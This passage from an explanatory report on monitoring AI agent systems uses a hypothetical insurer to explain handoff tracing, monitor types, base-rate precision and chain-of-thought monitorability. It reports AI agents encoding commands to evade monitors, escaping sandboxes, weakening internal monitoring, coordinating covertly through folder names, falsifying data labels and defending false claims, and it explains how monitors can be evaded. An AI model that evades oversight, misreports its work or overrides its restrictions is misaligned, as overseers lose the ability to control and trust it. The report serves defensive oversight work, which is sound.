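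Seyedghorban and colleagues built a tool that records each message between agents twice, once when it is sent and once when it is received. Both records contain the two agents' names, an identifier for the message and a fingerprint of its text. A sent message with no matching receipt has probably gone missing, and if the fingerprints differ, the text changed on the way. The researchers ran the tool on a small demonstration and on ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles write software together. They measured the effect of faults on running time, so their results don't show whether engineers find mistakes faster with these records.

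A dashboard can also use records of handoffs to draw an interaction graph, with each agent as a point and each exchange as a line. The insurer would expect lines from the coordinator to the other three agents. A new line between the document reader and the payment agent would mean that somebody had changed the process or that the agents had found another way to work.

In OpenAI's test, the graph should have had no lines. A graph built only from official handoffs would have stayed empty even though the agents were communicating, because they did so through folder names. To reveal the board, the graph would also have needed a line from each agent that created a folder to every agent that later read its name. METR did something similar afterwards by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

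Drawing such lines during live operation could clutter the display. Thousands of agents may read the same software package or price list, and lines through every shared item would connect nearly all of them. The dashboard could instead draw lines only through items that an agent created or changed. Even then, the 1,200 agents on the board could have formed up to 719,400 pairs, so the display would need to group them or show only new connections. METR's reconstruction suggests that the method works for an investigation, but it gives no false-alarm rate for live monitoring.

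### Measuring the whole system

A limit on each agent doesn't cap what the agents do together. The insurer's payment agent can pay claims of up to £5,000. If 12 running copies each pay £4,500 to the same roofer, every payment is within the limit but the total is £54,000. A chart of total payments to each account, across all agents, would show this immediately.

Other useful measures include messages per completed claim, the share of assignments that come from one agent, and the number of agents that contact the same unfamiliar service. Measures like these could have drawn attention to OpenAI's agents. METR estimates that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Someone who couldn't interpret the agents' messages could still see a sudden shift of that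 size.

These totals can also rise for harmless reasons. After a storm, dozens of claims agents may well contact the same roofer on the same morning. The insurer can reduce false alarms by comparing payments with the weather and the number of new claims, but a person will still have to check the remaining alarms. The totals don't show which agent or instruction was responsible, so the insurer needs the handoff records to find out.

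### Testing with deliberate faults

Fault injection means causing a known problem on purpose and watching what happens. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can delay, drop or shorten a message between agents, make an agent's tool fail, or return a malformed answer from a model. It marks the affected span so an engineer can compare the faulty run with a normal one.

The researchers tried one-second delays on 30 programming tasks. They ran each task five times without a fault and five times with each type of delay. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay and called the result amplification. A value of 1 means a one-second delay made the whole run one second longer.

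| System | Where the delay was | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent demonstration | Model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Two-agent demonstration | Handoff | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | Model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Handoff | 59.2 | 6.6 |

ChatDev runs with a one-second delay took 48 to 59 seconds longer on average. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a small disturbance cascading through many later interactions. That may be partly right, but language models also vary from run to run. If two normal runs of the same task differ by 30 seconds, comparing them would suggest that a one-second delay had been amplified 30 times, even with no cascade. The medians are far below the means, so a few very slow runs probably account for much of the average. Which delay looks worse also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. Before trusting such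 a result, an engineer should measure how much normal runs vary.

Fault injection also produces failures with known causes, which researchers need for testing attribution methods. Seyedghorban and colleagues describe two projects that do this. AEGIS inserts errors into successful runs, and AgenTracer replays runs with selected steps changed, so researchers know the decisive step from the start. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and they don't represent harm that has no single cause.

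The insurer can test its dashboard by planting errors. In a copy of the system that can't send real money, one engineer might plant 20 mistakes, such as a wrong excess, a missing invoice, an invented plumber and a dropped trace identifier. Colleagues who don't know where the mistakes are would then try to trace each wrong result to its cause. If they found nine of the ten mistakes inside single agents but only three of the ten in handoffs and shared files, the insurer would know to improve its records of handoffs and shared files first.

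## How does the system decide what to flag?

The insurer's record of 5,000 claims a day is of little use until a monitor picks out the few that need attention. A monitor examines agents' records and marks, or flags, those that look suspect. Monitors range from one-line rules to language models that read a whole session, and the insurer will probably need several kinds because each makes different mistakes.

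### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Example at the insurer | What it reads | Cost and delay | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Flag any payment above £5,000 | One event | Almost nothing; milliseconds | Misses anything just inside the limit |
| Sequence test | Flag a payment with no earlier fraud score | The ordered steps of a claim | Low; milliseconds after the last step arrives | False flags when a record is late or lost |
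| Statistical baseline | Flag a claim for which the document reader opens far more files than usual | Counts and averages over weeks | Low; immediate for one claim, days for a trend | Flags unusual but harmless work; misses slow change |
| Model judge | Flag a session in which an agent tells a customer it checked a policy that it never opened | The session's text and tool calls | Pence per session; seconds to minutes | Misreads the context; accepts a plausible excuse |

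A fixed rule compares one record with a limit or a list. Staff can read it, test it and explain to an auditor why it raised a flag. But a rule that flags payments over £5,000 would miss a £9,000 claim paid in two instalments of £4,500. Rules that search for particular words are just as easy to get past. OpenAI has caught coding agents writing commands in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A rule that searches for a forbidden command by name would miss the encoded version.

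A sequence test tracks the stage each claim has reached. A fraud score moves a claim from "received" to "scored", and a decision moves it to "approved". A payment at any stage other than "approved" raises a flag. The test can also catch actions that are each permitted but look suspicious together, such as changing a customer's bank details, paying a claim and changing the details back.

The test needs complete records in the right order. If 1% of fraud scores go missing on the way to the database, the test will wrongly flag about 50 claims a day. In the burst-pipe claim, the fraud score arrived about five seconds before the payment started, so a six-second difference between two machines' clocks could make the payment appear to come first.

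A statistical baseline describes normal behaviour, and the monitor flags large departures from it. Suppose the document reader opens an average of 6 files per claim, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2. If it opens 15 files for one claim, that count is (15 − 6)/2 = 4.5 standard deviations above average. The insurer might flag any count more than 4 standard deviations above average.

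If the file counts followed a bell curve, that threshold would flag a harmless claim about once a week. Real counts rarely follow one, because a flood claim can come with 40 photographs. For a distribution of unknown shape, the only guarantee is that no more than 1 claim in 17 lies that far above average, so the threshold could flag up to 294 claims a day. The insurer has to measure the real rate on past claims.

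When a baseline updates itself, bad behaviour can also become part of it. If the reader opens 5% more files each week and the insurer recalculates the average from the last four weeks, no single week stands out. After a year, the reader is opening more than 12 times as many files. Comparing each month with a fixed month from before the change would show the rise.

A model judge is a language model with written instructions about what counts as misconduct. It reads the session and returns a verdict, usually with a severity and a reason. It can detect problems that depend on meaning, such as a false statement to a customer, but it costs far more than the other monitors. The four recorded model calls in the burst-pipe claim used 26,700 tokens. At the same prices, having a judge read them all and write a 300-token verdict would cost 5.6p, nearly as much as the 6.3p for handling the claim. At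 5,000 claims a day, the judge would cost £282 a day.

### How good are model judges?

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a language model could effectively flag another model's misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. The misbehaviour included rigging the tests in coding tasks and deceiving users.

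The choice of judge model affects how many cases a monitor detects. In October 2026, OpenAI said that monitors based on its GPT-5.6 Sol model had detected significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. It gave no detection rates, and part of the difference came from its engineers having tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. A company that changes its judge model will therefore probably need to rewrite the instructions and test them again.

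A judge can correctly detect that a session went wrong but misidentify where, as often happened in the failure-attribution tests by Zhang and colleagues. Judges can also give too much weight to signs of completion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models. One model submitted work every time, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44% of the tasks. A judge that treated submission as success would have been wrong about more than half of that model's runs.

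Vendors sometimes describe a judge's quality by how often it agrees with a human reviewer, which can be misleading when harm is rare. Jarmak gives an example with 100 items. Two graders both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, so they agree 90% of the time. Each passes 90 items, so chance alone would produce agreement on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

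kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Two graders that passed everything would agree 100% of the time and never find a fault.

The sample also needs enough harmful cases. If 2% of items are harmful, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 known harmful cases, one miss changes it by 2.5 points. A sample with so many harmful cases no longer resembles normal traffic, so the insurer has to reweight the results to predict how many flags the judge will raise in live operation.

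### Why most flags can be false

Three measures describe a monitor's performance:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly harmful cases that it flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, and that a monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate.

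| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor finds nine of the ten harmful sessions, but its precision is 9/1,009, or about 0.9%. The false flags outnumber the true ones because harmless sessions are so common that even a tiny share of them is a large number. This is the base-rate problem, named after the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

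precision = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Raising sensitivity to 100% would add one true flag and leave precision at about 1%. For half the flags to be true, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless sessions.

By the same formula, this monitor would have a precision of 99.9% in a vendor's test where half the sessions were harmful, so precision in such a test is a poor guide to precision at the insurer. Buyers should ask for the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, then estimate precision with their own base rate. Those two rates don't depend directly on the share of harmful sessions in the test, though they can change between a test and live use.

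### What a second stage changes

A second monitor can examine the 1,009 flagged sessions more closely. If it keeps 90% of the true flags, the number of false flags that remain depends on whether the two monitors make the same mistakes.

| Second stage | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Keeps 1% of the false flags | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Keeps 30% of the false flags | 8.1 | 300 | 2.6% |

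The second row is based on the assumption that the monitors' errors are independent, so the second monitor is no more likely to wrongly flag a harmless session that the first one flagged than any other harmless session. The third row is often more realistic, because a harmless session that the first monitor flagged probably does look suspicious. For example, a claims handler may have asked the agent to test the fraud rules. A second language model reading the same text may well make the same mistake. The insurer should therefore measure the second stage on sessions that the first stage flagged, because a low false-positive rate on ordinary sessions can't be used to predict how it will perform on those.

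Adding a stage also loses some true cases. Average sensitivity falls from 90% to 81% here, because the second monitor checks only what the first one flagged and rejects a tenth of the true flags. To miss fewer cases, the insurer could run both monitors on every session and accept a flag from either. Two monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same sessions. Accepting a flag from either monitor also adds false flags.

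Monitors are less likely to make the same errors if they use different evidence. A model judge might read the agent's explanation of a payment while a sequence test checks the payment system's log. A persuasive explanation can mislead the judge but does not change the log.

Staging mainly saves money. At 5.6p per session, running the judge on all 1,000,000 sessions would cost about £56,000, while running it on 1,009 flagged sessions would cost about £57. The saving is worthwhile only if the cheap first monitor catches most of the sessions that matter.

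### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI's March 2026 report on the coding agents its staff use gives the fullest public example of a model judge. The judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. OpenAI says less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic was outside the system, most of it from bespoke or local set-ups.

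The judge gave each case a severity, and the more serious ones went to people for review within 30 minutes. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, the deliberate pursuit of hidden aims. About 1,000 conversations received moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were staging misbehaviour to test the system.

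Agents had encoded commands to get past monitors, called other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. After hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent began telling the supposed user to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, but it had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

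These figures put a rough upper limit on the false-positive rate. Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, they would amount to no more than 0.01% of trajectories, a tenth of the rate in the worked example. The rate per conversation could be higher, because alerts are counted by conversation and one conversation may contain several trajectories.

The report gave no measured rate of missed cases. The judge flagged every interaction that employees had reported independently, as well as others. This is encouraging but weak evidence of sensitivity, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice, and a monitor could catch all of those cases while missing the well-hidden ones.

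The high coverage applied only to coding agents. OpenAI later acknowledged that its misalignment monitors were not running in the cybersecurity tests where the July attack on Hugging Face began. An outside review also found gaps in the monitoring of coding traffic. The usefulness of a coverage figure therefore depends on which activities it covers.

### Can a model judge its own kind?

One reader of the March report asked why anyone should trust the latest AI to monitor itself, since another copy of a scheming model might choose not to report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to measure collusion. The researcher argued that it made sense for now to rely mainly on the most capable models, partly because most of the misbehaviour came from models fixating on completing the task. OpenAI also ran several monitors over each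 trajectory, including some based on older models.

This is a reasonable answer for that kind of misbehaviour, because a separate monitor has no obvious reason to conceal that an agent rigged a test to finish its coding task. But two models can miss the same thing without colluding. Models from one company probably share much of their training, and a small model trained on a larger one's output may inherit its faults. An older model from the same company is therefore only partly independent. A monitor from another developer might share fewer blind spots, but the company would have to send its records to that developer or run the developer's model itself.

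Another reader asked how OpenAI tested its monitors against attacks designed to evade them. The researcher replied in March that a model would first have to plan such an attack, and that monitors should catch the planning because current models seemed unable to control their chain of thought. The researcher also said that red-teaming the monitor, or attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses, was a high priority. By October, OpenAI was reporting that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. This weakens the researcher's argument and makes red-teaming more important.

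### Four layers instead of one judge

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger system that uses little computing power on most traffic and more on suspicious cases.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity |
| 1. Model-based reviewer | A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
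| 2. Investigative agent | An agent reconstructs the case, reads the longer history and can run code in isolation |
| 3. Automated investigation | For sensitive work, software compares the transcript with network logs and other records before alerting a person |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag also goes to the reviewer. In the worked example, this sample would add about 50,000 sessions and have only a 5% chance of including the one harmful session that the first monitor missed.

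Training runs of the most advanced models and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. The insurer couldn't copy the probes with a rented model, because the provider doesn't normally expose the model's internal activity. The insurer could still copy the third layer, which checks the transcript against evidence the agent didn't write.

OpenAI gives two examples of the system's speed. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment. The second example, from September, is better evidence because it happened live. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later.

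False alarms still limit the system. OpenAI allows alerts to page staff at any hour only for its most advanced training runs. Most other alerts reach staff during working hours, and paging is turned off for internal Codex traffic.

Some of OpenAI's customers get a version of this monitoring for models that cross OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. It can pause a conversation and automatically alert the customer's security team, and the customer could display these alerts on a dashboard. It doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It covers tool-using requests made through OpenAI's Responses interface but not through its Chat Completions interface, so customers need to know which one their agents use.

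### Block the action or flag it afterwards?

A monitor can hold an action until the check is complete, or let the action proceed and flag it later. Only holding the action can prevent harm that nobody can undo. In the 18 minutes before a person began reviewing OpenAI's September incident, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would have taken 360. If one of them sent a customer's medical file to an outside firm, a later flag could prompt an investigation but couldn't undo the disclosure.

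Blocking delays harmless work as well. A five-second check before the burst-pipe payment would barely matter in a claim that took half a minute, but the same check before each of 50 tool calls would add more than four minutes. Fixed rules and sequence tests are usually fast enough to run before every call, so the insurer could use the model judge only for payments, messages to outsiders and deletions.

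Longer tasks are also more likely to be interrupted by mistake. If a check wrongly blocks a fraction *f* of harmless steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a harmless task of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For harmless tasks of 50 steps, an error rate of 0.1% interrupts about 5% of tasks, and a rate of 1% interrupts about 39%.

Whether to hold a flagged action depends on what a mistake costs in each direction. If *p* is the chance that the flagged action is harmful, *L* the loss that a hold would prevent and *C* the cost of holding a harmless action, a hold is worthwhile when:

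*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

At the worked example's precision of 0.9%, a hold is worthwhile only if the preventable loss is more than 111 times the cost of a needless hold. If each hold costs the insurer £5 in staff time and annoyance to customers, holding makes sense for losses above about £555. That would justify holding a flagged payment of £1,840, even though the flag is almost certainly false, provided the insurer has enough staff to review the held payments. There would be no need to hold a draft letter, because a claims handler will read it anyway.

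Later review can find behaviour that nobody thought to block. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* describes a model that OpenAI trained to keep working for long periods without giving up. When the model reached the limits of its isolated environment, it sometimes tried to escape. Because the deployment was small and monitored, OpenAI could pause access, write new tests based on what it had seen, strengthen the safeguards and restore access under continued monitoring.

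OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that safeguards which block actions also limit what the company can learn about how models would act without them. The insurer should at least record each blocked attempt and what the agent did next. If the payment agent is blocked from paying £5,400 and then tries two payments of £2,700, the two smaller payments deserve more attention than the original attempt.

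Developers have another reason to keep some monitoring separate. OpenAI found that penalising a model in training for bad thoughts can teach it to hide them, so the company leaves a training run's rewards unchanged when a monitor flags it. It also runs this monitoring asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for the result. A company that just uses agents faces this problem only if it trains or fine-tunes a model on its monitor's verdicts.

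OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may prevent the harm or alert staff in time to limit it. The insurer can do the same, with fast checks before payments and a slower judge that reads completed claims.

A block works only if the agent can't get round it. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead, from a gate, which controls whether the action can happen. The agent also mustn't be able to change the gate. In October, The Straits Times reported OpenAI's disclosure that two agents had weakened parts of its monitoring during coding tasks (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). The insurer's gate therefore belongs in the payment system, under a login that no agent holds.

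To test the gate, an engineer can submit a forbidden payment in a copy of the system that can't send real money, then switch the monitor off and submit it again. If the second payment goes through, the insurer's gate has the same weakness as the Copilot Studio check that lets an agent proceed when the monitor doesn't respond in time.

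## Can the record show why an agent acted, and whether it acted rightly?

When a monitor flags a payment, someone has to work out what happened, why, and whether the result was correct. Suppose a flag leads a claims handler to the burst-pipe claim. The policy covers sudden bursts but not leaks that have gone on for months. In the file, a plumber's report mentions a corroded joint, and the customer's broker writes in a note that an expert considers the claim covered. The coordinator approved the claim, and the payment agent sent £1,840.

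| Question | What the record contains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Ten spans covering the documents, the fraud score, the decision and the payment, plus a matching entry in the payment ledger | Only the vendor's steps inside the fraud checker |
| Why did the coordinator approve the claim? | Its written reasoning, which cites the plumber's report and leaves out the broker's note | Whether the note influenced the decision |
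| Was the approval correct? | The policy, the report and the photographs | Whether the pipe burst suddenly |

Recording more spans wouldn't show whether the note influenced the approval or what caused the leak, because spans don't capture what happens inside the model or in a pipe in somebody's kitchen.

### What a chain of thought is evidence of

The coordinator's written reasoning is its chain of thought, which the model can draw on while producing its answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests treating this text more as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning than as an account of how the model reached its answer.

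A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a monitor can use it to detect some property of the agent's behaviour, such as cheating on a test. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. A chain of thought could leave out half the computation and still reveal a fraud, or it could be entirely faithful but too technical for the monitor to judge.

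The claims handler can rely more on what the reasoning contains than on what it omits. If the coordinator had written "the broker's expert considers this covered, so approve", the handler could conclude that the note very probably influenced the decision. The absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the note had no influence, and several experiments have tried to measure how much weaker.

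### How often reasoning leaves out what mattered

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint, much like the broker's note, was a claim that a Stanford professor believed a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a second model checked its chain of thought for an acknowledgement that it had relied on the hint.

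The models switched answers 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size didn't explain the difference. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. They acknowledged a hint least often, at 35.5%, when it said they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

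The professor figure allows a rough calculation for the insurer. Suppose a broker's note sways 200 of every 1,000 approvals. If the reasoning mentions the note in 53.9% of those, about 92 swayed approvals don't mention it. If the reasoning never mentions the note in the other 800, then 92 of the 892 approvals without a mention, or about 10%, were swayed. Finding no mention would therefore lower the handler's estimate of the chance that a note swayed the approval from 20% to about 10%, which is only a little reassurance.

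Such rates depend partly on how they are measured. When Young used a different method to classify the same responses, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1, scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in another group's earlier study, which used less explicit hints.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions in opposite pairs, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models regularly answered "no" to both and changed their facts or arguments to fit each answer. Among 4,834 pairs, this happened in 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini but in only 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The paper acknowledges that rewording a question might also explain the contradictions, by changing the facts a model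 recalls.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection to hint tests. It argues that leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the text unfaithful, because nobody should expect a model's computation to fit neatly into a step-by-step narrative. A human claims handler's file note leaves things out too. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know what the text left out.

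### Do hard tasks force the reasoning into the open?

If a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, a monitor can read them. By this argument, monitors should work best on difficult tasks, which include many of the most dangerous things an agent could do.

There is decent evidence that a model's written reasoning is more revealing when the task is hard enough to require it. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, repeating an experiment previously run on Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, every model followed the hint without disclosing it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance would explain. When using the hint required a calculation, the models followed it about as often as expected without any hint. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also found, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*,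 that leading models' reasoning on hard problems was mostly readable and complete enough for a person to reach the same answer. They caution that their method measures normal behaviour, so it can't replace tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models a medical diagnosis task and looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. A model may need to write out one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer without any written step. Similarly, the coordinator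 might need to write out its calculation of the excess, while the broker's note influences the decision without being mentioned.

The insurer can adapt their method. Suppose it runs the coordinator's decision step 1,000 times on the burst-pipe file with the broker's note and 1,000 times without it, and the coordinator approves the claim 600 times and 450 times respectively. The note then accounts for at least this share of the approvals made with it:

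(600 − 450) / 600 = 25%

At 1p per run, the test costs about £20. It would show that the note has an influence it shouldn't have, and the insurer could then remove such notes from the files the coordinator reads. But it couldn't show whether the approval on the day was one of the 25%. Bürger and colleagues likewise apply their results only to large sets of responses.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less informative

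A chain of thought can also become less useful from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave a monitor three views of each model's work and asked it questions about what the model had done.

| What the monitor read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths of reasoning |
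| Actions and final answers only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths of output |

Most of the loss came from Astra writing less reasoning, sometimes almost none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, the gap mostly disappeared for longer ones. It remained in a few tests, including one where a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions. Astra's reasoning there contained what looked like an independent justification, which is what the claims handler fears with the broker's note.

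OpenAI also tested how well models could follow instructions about the wording of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Researchers prefer a low rate because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape what a monitor sees.

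The evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so these results don't show that it hides its reasoning in normal use. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do the reasoning it needed for a task while concealing it in unrelated text. Monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught far more sabotage than monitors that saw only its reasoning.

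OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor relied on the models' chains of thought, however, so less informative reasoning could also lower the count. Tests that measured outcomes avoid this problem and also favour Astra. In simulated workplace tasks under the standard confirmation rules, Astra caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

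Actions alone are often enough to expose something drastic, like a deleted database, but they are less useful for judging intent. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in a test, whose actions may look just like those of a model that lacks the ability.

### Why training against a monitor can spoil it

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes the coordinator and penalises it whenever a monitor finds "the broker wants this paid" in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty either by ignoring the broker or by following the broker and leaving out the sentence. Both earn the same reward, so training may strengthen either habit. The flags will disappear in both cases, so the insurer can no longer use them to tell which habit the model has learned.

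Repeatedly rewriting the coordinator's instructions until the monitor stops raising flags probably creates a milder version of the same problem. The insurer can guard against this by choosing at least one check, such as the comparison of runs with and without the note, and using it only to see whether behaviour has changed, not to guide the rewriting.

Developers can make this mistake by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought, against its own policy, while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm to monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Avoiding the mistake does not guarantee a stable signal either. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training, and OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning was not a significant cause.

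### What a customer gets when the vendor hides the reasoning

All these experiments depended on access to the model's reasoning, which a vendor may withhold along with other parts of its logs. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw chain of thought, a processed version such as a summary, and the explanation written for the user. Each step from the first level to the last can lose or distort information.

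The coordinator's raw reasoning might read: "Corroded joint. Could be gradual damage, which isn't covered. Broker's expert thinks it is. Probably fine." A summary might read: "Reviewed the plumber's report and confirmed cover." The summary isn't exactly false, but it leaves out the coordinator's doubt and any mention of the broker's expert. Li and colleagues argue that summaries can remove hesitation and self-correction and make reasoning look more coherent than it was, though they did not test any vendor's summaries.

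There is little direct evidence on summaries. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites an evaluation of how much summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the reader's ability and how much of the original prompt they could see. A customer who stores the summary without the prompt may therefore get little from it.

The loss is clearer for explanations written for users. Young searched for words associated with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Keyword searches are crude, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

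Even professional testers don't always see a model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chains of thought and had to use an older model for one of its comparisons. A customer can ask which version of the reasoning it will receive, whether the vendor keeps the raw version, and whether the vendor runs its own monitor over the raw version. If the customer receives a summary, the dashboard should label it as one, because a compliance officer will reasonably assume that a panel headed "agent's reasoning" shows the original.

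### Why asking the agent afterwards doesn't settle it

If the claims handler asked the coordinator why it approved the claim, the model would generate a new answer from the file and the conversation. It has no record of its earlier computation, so the answer may be a plausible reconstruction.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, found models giving reasons that didn't match their choices. They gave four models the option of reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI monitor or a human one. Models that chose the AI often explained that it was more efficient, although nothing in the monitors' descriptions suggested this. When the researchers also offered junior, senior and lead human reviewers, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior reviewer and almost never the lead, a pattern that leniency explains better than efficiency does.

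When the models could choose whether to report, they reported only about 16% of the cases that an outside judge considered worth reporting. Golchin and Wetter add that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. But in one of their examples, the model reported a case as low-severity that the judge rated as high-severity, so some of the missing high-severity reports may be cases that models reported as less severe.

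An agent may also stand by a false record. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In some follow-up conversations, it repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

The agent's explanation can still be useful as a lead. If the coordinator attributes its decision to a photograph on page 6, the handler can check whether the document reader ever opened that page. If it didn't, the explanation is wrong. If it did, the photograph was available, but it may not have been the reason for the decision.

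### When nobody knows the right answer yet

Knowing why the coordinator approved the claim wouldn't show that the approval was right. To measure correctness, the insurer needs ground truth, an answer established independently of the agent. Reid and colleagues point out that software is unusual because a program can often check the output and errors surface quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person's assessment, and there may be no known best answer to compare a long-term plan with.

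One insurance claim can raise three kinds of question. A program can check that the £1,840 payout equals the invoice minus the excess. Someone who knows the policy has to judge whether a corroded joint counts as gradual damage. There may never be a definite answer to whether it was wise to pay quickly instead of sending an inspector.

Many mistakes, such as the document reader misreading the excess, leave no technical trace. A dashboard panel that counts claims finished without a technical error should therefore be labelled "completed", not "successful".

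Other outcomes arrive months later. Suppose customers eventually overturn 4% of the insurer's refusals on appeal, but only a quarter of those appeals succeed within two months. Refusals from two months ago will show an error rate of 1%, and refusals from last year will show 4%. On a chart, the agents will seem to be improving even if their true error rate hasn't changed. The insurer can avoid this by comparing each month's refusals at the same age, for example six months after the decision.

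Even a complete set of appeals would give a biased picture of an agent's mistakes, because some customers accept a wrong refusal and hardly anyone complains about being overpaid.

### Three ways to check the result

| Method | Best suited to | Typical delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts review a random sample | Judgements, such as whether the policy covers a corroded joint | Days | Experts disagree, and small samples give imprecise rates |
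| Outcome checks in the affected system | Facts that another system records, such as the amount, the account or a later appeal | Seconds to months | Nobody records some outcomes |
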